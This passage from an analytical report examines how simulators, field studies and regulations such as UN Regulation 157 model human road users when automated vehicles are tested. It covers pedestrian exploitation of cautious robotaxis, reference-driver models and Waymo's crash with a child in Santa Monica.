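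Some researchers prefer log replay because of these doubts. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replays recordings in the test, so that errors in the traffic model cannot affect the score. This makes results easy to reproduce. But log replay is also a human model, one in which people never react. On the hard set, Diffusion Planner scores higher than PDM-Closed under log replay but lower with rule-based drivers. Papers on new planners often still report both kinds of score. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), for example, does so and shows the same reversal between the two older planners.

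### When the car and the test share a human model

A test is *circular* if it judges a car using the same assumptions about people that the car's developers used to build it. Such a test cannot reveal errors in those assumptions. This problem affects the zebra-crossing study and several of the planners.

Distelzweig and colleagues compared two planners that choose from the same kind of candidate paths. SPDM assumes that other vehicles will keep their present speed whatever the tested car does. BIBeR predicts several possible paths for each vehicle, then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of those paths and its own plan, each in response to the other. In 30 lane-change scenes, SPDM scored 84 and BIBeR 81 in rule-based traffic, but with SMART drivers BIBeR scored 70 and SPDM 63.

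The researchers explain that constant speed is a good short-term prediction for IDM drivers. For tests in rule-based traffic, they therefore made a version of BIBeR that first filters its candidate paths using constant-speed predictions. This raised its lane-change score from 81 to 84.5. They acknowledge that the filter partly compensates for unrealistic simulated drivers. But a developer who made the same change only to raise a score would be adapting the car to the simulator's model of human drivers.

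CaRL trained among IDM drivers, which may partly explain why it lost 37 points in dense lane changes. It lost only 3 points on the ordinary and hard sets, so most of its skill carried over to the new drivers. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training it among SMART drivers next. That could well improve CaRL, but SMART would then no longer be an independent test of it.

Developers can detect this dependence by testing with at least one human model that was kept out of training and tuning. That model should come from a different kind of source, since two models fitted to the same recordings may share errors. For the zebra crossing, this would mean testing all four braking distances on jaywalkers, new COMMOTIONS individuals and a pedestrian model from another team. A setting that passed with all of them would be a safer choice than one that passed only with the model used to tune it.

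### Checking verdicts against the road

Even if every simulator produced the same results, they could all be wrong about how people behave. To settle the disagreement between the two nuPlan experiments, researchers would need to score several versions of driving software in every simulator and see which simulator best predicted the versions' safety records in real traffic. Neither team made this comparison. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that evaluation methods lag behind the models.

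Comparing two versions of driving software by their crash records alone would take a long time. If one version has 3 crashes per million miles and the other has 2, each would have to drive about 40 million miles to give researchers an 80% chance of showing that the difference was not due to luck. If the developers changed the software before then, the count would have to start again.

Reactions to lane changes are much more common than crashes, and the simulators predict different ones. Researchers could collect 1,000 real cases of an automated car moving into another driver's lane, then start each simulator from the same moment with the car on the same path. They could compare how soon and how hard the real and simulated drivers behind braked, and whether they sped up to close the gap. The IDM would predict immediate braking in many of these cases. If real drivers often waited or closed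 the gap, the IDM's scores for pushy planners would be too high. A simulator that got these reactions wrong would be a poor choice for testing lane changes, though it could get them right and still be wrong about crashes.

For the zebra crossing, researchers could put people in a walk-in simulator with virtual cars that used each of the four braking distances. If COMMOTIONS is right, the setting tuned on random human-like pedestrians should produce some PETs below 1.5 seconds, and the jaywalker setting should produce more sudden braking than the other two tuned settings. The experiment would need far more people than the 20 in the headset study, because only eight of the 100 simulated individuals had a low PET with the default car, and only at certain starting times.

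## Whether pedestrians do take advantage of cautious vehicles

Policy B, the hypothetical car that slows for anyone at the kerb, gets stuck only if people learn that it always stops and start stepping out in front of it. Driverless shuttles were running on public streets in Europe by 2014, and robotaxis now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week in the United States, so people have had time to learn. Researchers have looked for this behaviour using disguised cars, video, virtual reality and questionnaires. Much of the behaviour they and journalists have recorded has other explanations.

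### Why people step out in front of driverless vehicles

A woman who steps out in front of a driverless car may be crossing with confidence, as she would in front of a careful human driver. She may be curious whether the car will stop. She may want to annoy its owner or damage it, which is harassment. Or she may no longer wait because the last twenty of these cars all stopped for her, which is the learned exploitation that a strategic model predicts. The distinction matters to testers because these behaviours will probably develop differently as people get used to the cars.

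| Behaviour | Example | Likely trend |
|---|---|---|
| Confident crossing | Walking onto a zebra crossing without waiting for a wave from the driver | Rises a little, then levels off |
| Curiosity | Jumping out to see whether the car stops | Fades |
| Harassment | Throwing rocks at the car | Depends mostly on public anger |
| Learned exploitation | Taking a gap that the same person would refuse if a human were driving | Grows |

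To show that pedestrians learn to take advantage of cautious vehicles, researchers would have to compare driverless vehicles with human-driven ones and observe the same people or streets over time, and none of the main studies did both.

### A driver disguised as a car seat

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) made an ordinary car look driverless by hiding its driver in a costume shaped like a car seat. They added dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". On three days, the driver encountered people at the exit of a campus parking lot, where pedestrians had priority, and at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. The team filmed 67 people and interviewed 30 of them. Among those interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself.

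Judging by the paths people took, they crossed normally. Only two clearly walked around the car to avoid it, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved forward again as people were about to cross. Some pedestrians hesitated when this happened, but most still crossed, and only one seemed upset.

This is fairly good evidence that an empty driver's seat does not by itself make people reckless. It is weak evidence about whether people exploit cautious cars, because pedestrians at the parking lot already had legal priority, so the car's caution gave them nothing extra. People also had only three days to learn how the car behaved, and the researchers did not film the same car with a visible driver. The sample was also small. If 1 person in 100 tested the car, a sample of 67 would include no such person about half the time.

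Other teams have since used hidden drivers, mainly to find out whether cars need lights or displays to replace eye contact. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) is one example. In *I, AV*, Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) report that some pedestrians gestured at a car with no visible driver, apparently to show that they meant to cross or to thank it. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) continued this work with human-like displays. Some people are evidently polite to a driverless car, at least when it is new to them.

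### Five tests in 23 hours of shuttle video

The best-documented real deployment is the European CityMobil2 project, which ran small driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) analysed all the available video, just over 23 hours, in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*. The shuttles travelled at 7 to 14 km/h and had been running for about four months in each town when filming began.

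The researchers recorded an interaction whenever someone entered the shuttle's path within about 5 metres of it, or stopped or changed course because of it. They sorted 516 interactions into five types.

| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 |
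| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 |

In five interactions, about 1% of the total, people tested the shuttle. Two middle-aged men, on separate occasions, jumped out to see whether it would stop. A teenage girl stuck out her leg, two teenage boys ran back and forth in front of the shuttle, and a man seemed to be communicating with its operator. With so few cases, the true share of tests could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%.

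People stopped for the shuttle about seven times as often as they tested it. At zebra crossings in Trikala, nine people let the shuttle go first even though they should have had priority. Madigan and colleagues suggest that people were unsure whether it would obey the rules.

But the categories could miss people who exploit the shuttle's caution. A man who crosses in front of it every morning because he knows it will brake would simply count among the 186 people who crossed ahead of it, since only conspicuous behaviour would count as a test. The researchers would have needed video of human-driven minibuses on the same routes to find out whether any of those 186 were taking advantage. They also note that many of the people filmed had probably met the shuttles only once or twice.

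The published figures don't support what has since been said about these trials. Camara and colleagues write that after a few days some pedestrians appeared to learn that the shuttles always stopped, and began stepping out on purpose about once every three hours. The video analysis did not follow individuals or compare early days with later ones, and the five tests it recorded average one every 4.7 hours. Charles Fox is an author of both papers, so the claim may draw on unpublished observations.

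Madigan's paper uses the phrase "every three hours" for near misses, but the figure seems to be a mistake, since 14 near misses in 23 hours is one every 1.7 hours. Only one of the 14, in which a man jumped out at dusk, clearly looks like someone testing the shuttle. In others, people had their backs to the shuttle, met it at a corner where they may have been hard to see, or seem to have believed they had priority. A tester who counted all 14 as exploitation would wrongly include people who were inattentive or confused.

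### Delay without exploitation

Cautious cars can be delayed even when pedestrians are trying to let them pass. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a case where a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The car slows, and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement.

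In The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, Brown writes that stopping was the cars' most common response to anything unusual. Drivers signal their intentions partly by speeding up or slowing down. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown argues that computers still struggle with this kind of interaction.

Enthusiasts chose which of these videos to upload, so the collection cannot show how often such incidents happen. It does show that testers should not conclude from lost time alone that pedestrians are exploiting a car. Pedestrians who, like the family, have seen a stopped car set off towards them also have good reason not to take advantage of the next one, because it may not wait.

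### Virtual cars and stated intentions

Virtual reality lets researchers control the car's behaviour exactly. Camara and colleagues ran three experiments with 11, 9 and 6 people, some of whom took part in more than one. Participants walked across a virtual road as a car approached at up to 30 km/h and adjusted its speed to their movements.

The pedestrians were cautious. They crossed before the car in 6 of 55 encounters in the first experiment and 12 of 130 in the second, about 10% in each. In the third, they crossed first in 30 of 88, or 34%. The researchers attribute the increase to the car's minimum speed, which was 15 km/h in the first two experiments and 4 km/h in the third. That is plausible, but the third experiment also used a smaller vehicle on a park path instead of a road.

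In the team's earlier laboratory games, players behaved as if losing a turn were worse than a collision. In virtual reality, the best-fitting model gave a heavy penalty to collisions and no value to saving time. People who think they are playing a game probably try to win it, so the early laboratory results are a poor guide to how much risk pedestrians will take. The virtual-reality estimate is also rough, because the data could not distinguish a large penalty from an infinite one.

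These experiments didn't test a car that always yields. The researchers programmed the virtual car never to stop completely, and they didn't tell participants that it was automated. The only hint of learning is that the six crossings in the first experiment usually came after the first few trials, once participants had a feel for how the car drove. A handful of crossings in one session is very weak evidence of how pedestrians in a neighbourhood would behave over several years.

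Questionnaire results are more worrying. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea eleven questions about how aggressively they would treat other vehicles. On average, the drivers reported a stronger intention to bully automated cars than human-driven ones. Men reported more intention to drive aggressively than women, younger people more than older people, and Chinese participants more than South Korean ones.

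Liu (2022) sets out two ideas about why people might or might not treat machines differently from people. One is that people apply social habits to computers without thinking, which would fit the pedestrians who thanked an empty car. The other is that they know a machine is not a person and adjust their manners accordingly. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times.

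The survey is the largest of these studies and one of the few to compare automated cars with human drivers directly. However, it measures what people say they would do, and they take no risk in answering. It also concerns drivers, who are protected by their cars. A follow-up survey of 956 people, *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, likewise showed a car repeatedly braking in front of another vehicle. A driver willing to do that to a robotaxi might still be unwilling to walk out in front of one.

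### Harassment and protest

*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) applies the word "griefing", which in online games means harassing other players, to the treatment of automated vehicles. The paper discusses cases from field studies with hidden drivers, as part of a range of public reactions from curiosity to vandalism. This range is useful to designers, who have to prepare for all of it, but a tester who combined it into one rate would be counting children's experiments together with criminal offences.

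Some of the early incidents were serious but did not depend on the cars being cautious. Stern reports in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* that police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 attacks on Waymo's test cars over a couple of years. People threw rocks, punctured a tyre, swerved towards the cars and in one case pointed a gun.

In *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, Schneier (2023) discusses protesters who campaigned by using driverless cars' caution to immobilise them. The protesters had clearly learned how the cars behave, but an adversarial model suits them better than a strategic one because they wanted to stop the cars, whereas a pedestrian who exploits a car wants to cross the road. The number of protesters depends on local politics, so a tester can check how a car responds to being trapped but can't assume that one city's rate of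 such incidents applies in another.

### What robotaxis have shown since 2025

Robotaxis now operate at a larger scale than any trial could. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026. The company could hardly have kept expanding if pedestrians had caused the gridlock that Millard-Ball imagined. This is reasonable evidence against the most extreme prediction, at least while robotaxis are a small share of traffic. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect that delays each car by a few minutes a day.

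The closest these reports come to showing that people learn to exploit cautious vehicles is in accounts of drivers, not pedestrians. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley says that Waymo's cars used to always let the other driver go when both reached a four-way stop at the same time. People had evidently noticed this. An earlier report in Gizmodo Australia describes human drivers who sometimes refused to give way to test cars at such junctions. Neither report measures how often this happened or whether it became more common.

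Waymo has since made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive". Bindley says they are now more likely to take their turn at a stop, and that people have seen them change lanes without signalling. Waymo told Bindley that it designs the cars to respect the rules of the road. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In the part of Bindley's article reprinted in Human Progress' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Ludwick adds that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy.

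Neither of these reasons involves pedestrians or drivers taking advantage of the cars. A passive car can hold up a busy street without anyone exploiting it. One San Francisco resident told the Journal about sitting for several minutes in a Waymo stuck behind a double-parked car. The change therefore shows that excessive caution has a commercial cost, but it isn't evidence that people caused that cost by adapting. Critics such as Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, object that the change undermines the safety case for the cars.

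One pedestrian's reaction supports part of the strategic argument. MotorBiscuit reports that Marc Schreiber was surprised when a Waymo accelerated through a crosswalk as soon as he was out of its way, and that he immediately concluded the company had reprogrammed its cars to be more aggressive. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some people keep track of a fleet's policy and revise their view of it after a single encounter.

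Pedestrians may also learn that these cars do not always stop. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* summarises a test by a newspaper columnist, after which Waymo acknowledged that it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians. Some of the columnist's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, and others found them too aggressive near schools. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

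Pedestrians in San Francisco have not widely taken advantage of Waymos, but if many of them doubt that the cars will stop, this is weak evidence of what people would do around Policy B.

Crash reports don't help much either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. Many of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers, but a pedestrian who successfully exploits a car's caution isn't hit and so never appears in these records.

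### Injuries from hard braking

Cautious driving can also hurt people inside the car. On 27 August 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury reports that companies had filed with the US workplace safety regulator. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that a contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers recorded 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Drivers at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described cars braking for debris that was not there.

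The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) that TechCrunch counted 16 injuries at Waymo's contractors and up to 8 at Zoox across 2024 and 2025. The injuries included whiplash, sprains and back pain, and came from sudden braking or swerving, not collisions. Both companies stress that their test fleets have driven millions of miles, and Zoox adds that hard braking is sometimes necessary. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these counts without the mileage for the same two years.

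Sudden braking also puts people behind the car at risk. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into Zoox after motorcycles ran into the back of two of its cars that braked suddenly. 凤凰网 adds that Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and that the regulator later closed the inquiry.

The reports do not blame these injuries on pedestrians who stepped out to exploit the cars, but the injuries are relevant because exploitation would cause more braking of the same kind. If someone steps out 1.5 seconds ahead of Policy A, the car has to brake at about 4.2 m/s² to stop in time, well above the 2.5 m/s² comfort limit from the zebra-crossing study. A strategic test that counted only collisions and delay would miss this harm to passengers and to the traffic behind.

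### How to measure a change over years

The most important missing evidence is on how pedestrians' behaviour changes over the long run in the same neighbourhoods. The hidden-driver car was on the road for three days, and the shuttle videos cover about a week in one town and a month in the other. Robotaxis have served some streets for years, but the reports about them consist of anecdotes, complaints and crash records. None of these sources can show whether people at a particular crossing take shorter gaps in traffic than they used to.

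Researchers could film crossings without signals in a city where robotaxi service is about to begin, then return after 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They would record which gaps people accept in front of robotaxis and in front of human-driven cars at the same speed and time to arrival. Similar crossings in a city without robotaxis would show whether pedestrians were becoming bolder for some other reason. If pedestrians were learning to exploit robotaxis, they would become more willing to take short gaps in front of robotaxis only. If they became equally bold with every car, the cause would more likely be something else, or they would be carrying a dangerous habit from robotaxis over to human drivers.

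The study is feasible. If people accept a certain gap 20% of the time in front of ordinary cars and 25% of the time in front of robotaxis, about 1,100 decisions in front of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need roughly twice as many at each date to show that a difference of that size had appeared between two dates. They would also need to know when the company changed its software, since a switch to more assertive driving would alter what people learn.

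The operators could probably answer the question sooner, because their cars' sensors track pedestrians throughout every trip. A company could publish how often people have stepped out in front of its cars in each district, month by month since service began there. Outside researchers would still have to film human-driven cars for comparison.

A laboratory study could separate learning from curiosity. Participants would return to a virtual crossing over several weeks, with one group meeting cars that always yield and another cars that yield most of the time. If the first group increasingly crossed in short gaps between cars, and kept doing so when a new model of driverless car appeared, they would have learned a general rule about such cars. Nobody can get hurt in virtual reality, so the study would be better evidence of learning than of how much risk people would take on a real road.

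### How large an effect a tester may assume

For ordinary crossing, the evidence supports starting from the assumption that people behave around automated vehicles as they do around human drivers. The only usable estimate of how often people test a vehicle out of curiosity is 1% of close interactions, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 2.3%. It comes from slow shuttles in two towns. The rate for cars is probably lower, because stepping in front of a car at 30 km/h takes more nerve. There is no measured rate for learned exploitation. Testers have no good reason to assume either that everyone will step out or that nobody will.

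A tester can still calculate how many pedestrians would have to take advantage of a cautious taxi for it to fail. Suppose the taxi drives past 200 waiting pedestrians a day and loses 8 seconds whenever one of them steps out. If 1% do so, it loses 16 seconds a day, and if all of them do, it loses 27 minutes. If the test allows 5 minutes of delay a day, the taxi passes unless about one in five steps out. No share observed so far comes close to that, so it would be hard to justify failing the taxi for delay today. The operator could be required to report how often people step out, and the tester could reconsider if the number rose.

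The limit on collisions leaves much less room for error. The car that fails to stop one time in a million passed easily in the earlier example, where people stepped out in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Adding curiosity tests at the shuttle rate of 1% raises the estimate to 1.1 collisions per 100 million encounters, just over the limit of one. Across the plausible range for that rate, the estimate runs from 0.4 to 2.4.

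The car could therefore pass or fail based on five incidents in two towns, even before the tester allows for any learning by pedestrians. Until someone measures how pedestrians' behaviour changes over time, it would be prudent to require such a car to stay within the collision limit even if people step out many times more often than they do now. A tenfold increase would be a defensible minimum, since curiosity alone might produce it.

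## Which human the rules take as their standard

Requiring a car to cope with ten times as many people stepping out makes its manufacturer responsible for what pedestrians do. Most people would not hold a sober, attentive human driver responsible for hitting a man who ran out from behind a van. Regulators have to decide whether an automated vehicle must protect people who behave unreasonably, or only do as well as a good driver would. Under IEEE 2846, developers start from what other road users might foreseeably do, while regulators who use a reference driver start from what a person behind the wheel could have prevented.

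### Two reference drivers for the motorway

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways. According to a copy of the text on the industry site MarkLines, the system must manage all situations and must not endanger its occupants or other road users. No system could meet that requirement literally, since another driver can always swerve into the car. The regulation therefore also refers to a "competent and careful" human driver, and an annex describes two computer models of such a driver.

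Engineers put the model driver into a simulated emergency. A crash counts as preventable if the model avoids it, and the automated car should then avoid it too. Otherwise, the crash counts as unpreventable. The models provide guidance and do not automatically decide the result. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle.

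One of them is the *competent and careful driver model* (CCDM). Suppose it is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, swerves towards its lane at a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s. The CCDM then works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane before the model notices anything. It crosses that limit after 0.25 seconds.
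2. The model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. By then 1.4 seconds have passed, and the gap has shrunk to 6 metres.
3. The model brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds. Here it is 0.6 seconds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², an emergency stop.

The model needs about 9.5 metres to lose the 10 m/s difference in speed, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of 26 km/h, and the crash counts as unpreventable.

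*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) points out that the regulation gives no reasons for these numbers, although the Japanese car industry has published some background. It also criticises the fixed delay, which is the same however abruptly the other car moves. If a car of ordinary width drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it is about 10 centimetres over the lane marking when the CCDM is ready to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over.

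The other model, the *Fuzzy Safety Model* (FSM), predicts where both vehicles are heading and can brake before the other car leaves its lane. "Fuzzy" means it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of applying a yes-or-no threshold. It uses two ratings, one for how far the driver is from leaving enough room to be safe and one for how close the situation is to a crash. While only the first is above zero, the model brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s². Once a crash seems imminent, it can brake at up to 6 m/s².

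### How the models did in 38 real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers' driving over two years. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept that driver's car at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when it would brake. The car that had cut in followed its recorded path.

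| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In 14 of the 38 events there would have been no crash even if nobody had braked. The CCDM crashed in 3 of the 24 events that required a reaction, or 13%. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM is "neither competent nor careful".

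The sample included only events in which the human driver had avoided a crash, so the CCDM could only do as well or worse. But only three of the 685 recorded cut-ins from which the researchers drew the sample ended in a crash. At that rate, 38 events would produce about 0.2 crashes, not three. The sample leaned towards serious events, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the sample represents average or slightly worse drivers better than it represents careful ones. However, they had left out drivers whom the records described as distracted, which would make the sample more careful. A model of a careful driver should probably have braked earlier than these people did.

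This makes the FSM's early braking easier to defend, but some of it was not a response to the cut-in. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, apparently because the other car had moved slightly within its own lane. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues review an earlier test on ordinary motorway traffic, in which the FSM often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

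The FSM had no crashes in 24 events that required a reaction, but with so small a sample, its true crash rate in such events could still be as high as 12%.

### One car, two verdicts

The same cut-in shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose an automated car starts braking 1.2 seconds after the other car begins to swerve. Suppose also that the automated car and a human driver both brake as hard as the CCDM, while the FSM brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s². The table compares the automated car with the human driver and both models, using the typical timing differences from the study.

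| Driver | Starts braking after | Gap at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDM | 1.4 s | 6 m | Hits at 26 km/h |
| Automated car | 1.2 s | 8 m | Hits at 17 km/h |
| Typical human | 0.9 s | 11 m | Avoids it by 1.5 m |
| FSM | 0.2 s | 18 m | Avoids it by 7 m |

The automated car passes if the standard is the CCDM, because that model could not have prevented the crash and hit harder than the car did, but it fails if the standard is the FSM, which treats the crash as preventable. The typical human in the study would also have avoided the crash, so a regulator who relied on the CCDM could approve a car that drives worse than ordinary people.

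An overcautious model causes the opposite problem, because it can fail an automated car that drives as well as a careful human. Olleja and colleagues describe a driver who drifts slightly towards the automated car's lane, straightens up, and swerves into it a second or two later. The FSM may already have slowed down because of the harmless drift, and so avoid a crash that no careful human could have prevented. Developers could respond by making their cars brake for every small movement in the next lane, which would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

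### Mannequins that never react

Regulators and rating bodies also test cars on real tracks, with a much simpler model of a human. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and the automatic emergency braking rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 use mannequins that a motorised platform pulls across the road. In the standard tests, the adult mannequin walks at 5 km/h or runs at 8 km/h, and the child mannequin runs out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. In other tests, the mannequin walks along the road ahead of the car, and the US rule also includes a test in which it stands still.

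The crossing mannequins move in a straight line at a constant speed. Engineers time them so that a car that didn't brake would hit them at a chosen point on its front, such as the middle. The mannequins do not look up, hesitate or jump back. Under the US rule, the car must avoid touching them at speeds of up to 60 km/h in the adult crossing tests and 50 km/h in the test with the hidden child.

These tests contain no reference driver. Euro NCAP can give a car partial points for slowing down before it hits the mannequin, but under the US rule any contact is a failure, even if a good human driver would have hit it too. American law favours this kind of test. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. Engineers can repeat a scripted crossing exactly, so two laboratories should reach the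 same verdict.

But the script also limits how difficult the test is for the car. In Euro NCAP's tests, the walking adult starts 4 metres from the path of the car's centre, and the running adult starts 6 metres from it. An alert system therefore has more than 2 seconds to detect either adult before they enter the car's path. Policy A, which needs 1.1 seconds at 30 km/h, would stop for both. Both adults also move much more slowly than the fastest pedestrians in the research. Euro NCAP's running adult moves at 2.2 m/s. In the earlier example of a woman who starts 4 metres from a car's path, a car that never slows in advance could hit her only if she moved faster than about 2.4 m/s.

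The tests were designed for emergency braking in cars with human drivers, where the system only has to help when the driver has failed. A mannequin that moves into the road without reacting to the car is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor way to test how an automated car behaves around people in general. The tests don't include pedestrians who wait for the car to slow down, change their minds halfway across or learn that the car always stops.

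### A global rule without a fixed driver

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the binding version, a UN Regulation, is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. The voluntary version is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada may write into their own laws. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy it.

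The binding version is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the central requirement, which is that a system must drive no worse than a competent and careful human would. The system must also be free from unreasonable risk. Regulation 157 describes the driver similarly, but Sidley reports that the draft global template sets no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their vehicle is safe enough. They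 must also keep monitoring the vehicle after it goes on sale and report serious events. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Sidley quotes another requirement from the draft, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Whether a system meets this requirement depends on what counts as causing a collision. If a girl runs out from behind a van and a car hits her at 30 km/h, the system's developers can argue that she caused the collision, while her parents can argue that driving past the van at that speed caused it. The draft also requires the system to reduce the severity of crashes it cannot avoid, but somebody first has to decide which crashes are unavoidable.

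Officials are writing guidance on how to interpret the rules. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, whether through a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or something else (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). According to a summary of another proposed text on GlobalAutoRegs, no single approach is presumed better, manufacturers may combine several, and they should take care in choosing and interpreting any data about human drivers. The forum was due to consider the guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

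This flexibility is there for a good reason, because Regulation 157 gave exact numbers and one of its model drivers turned out to be slower than real people. But two manufacturers could now both claim to match a competent and careful driver even if their model drivers' reaction times differ by half a second, which is the difference between a crash and a near miss in the cut-in above. The authority that reviews the safety case can reject a weak model if it has the expertise to recognise one. China's representative said that her country's rules will add more detailed provisions, so some regulators evidently want more than a general phrase.

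### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's researchers have built a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. This driver is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. Olleja and colleagues describe NIEON as a model based on surprise. The modelled driver expects other people to carry on as they were, and responds when events contradict that expectation strongly enough. A sudden swerve should therefore produce a faster response than a slow drift, whereas the CCDM uses the same fixed delay for both. Olleja and colleagues recommend that regulators consider the surprise-based approach.

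NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But careful driving takes more than attention, and the January 2026 crash in Santa Monica shows how much the other parts of it can matter.

A Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school. The car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph when it hit the child. In Waymo's model, a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the company said the car had performed exactly as planned.

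If the car and the modelled human both braked at 7 m/s², a rough calculation shows that the car started braking only about 0.3 seconds sooner. A human who reacted 0.1 seconds faster than the model would have hit the child at 12 mph, and one who reacted 0.2 seconds faster at about 9.5 mph. Attentive people's reaction times differ by at least that much, so 14 mph is at best a typical value. Waymo's conclusion that its car reacted better than a typical attentive driver is still plausible.

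The approach speed matters more. If the modelled human takes 1 second to start braking and hits the child at 14 mph, the child must have come into view about 8.9 metres ahead. Approaching at 15 mph, the same driver would have hit the child at about 8 mph, and at 13 mph would have stopped in time.

Waymo's car would have stopped in time from 15 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more room (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). This comparison leaves out the child's own movement and holds only if the child would have appeared at the same distance. But it supports Philip Koopman's argument that a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand.

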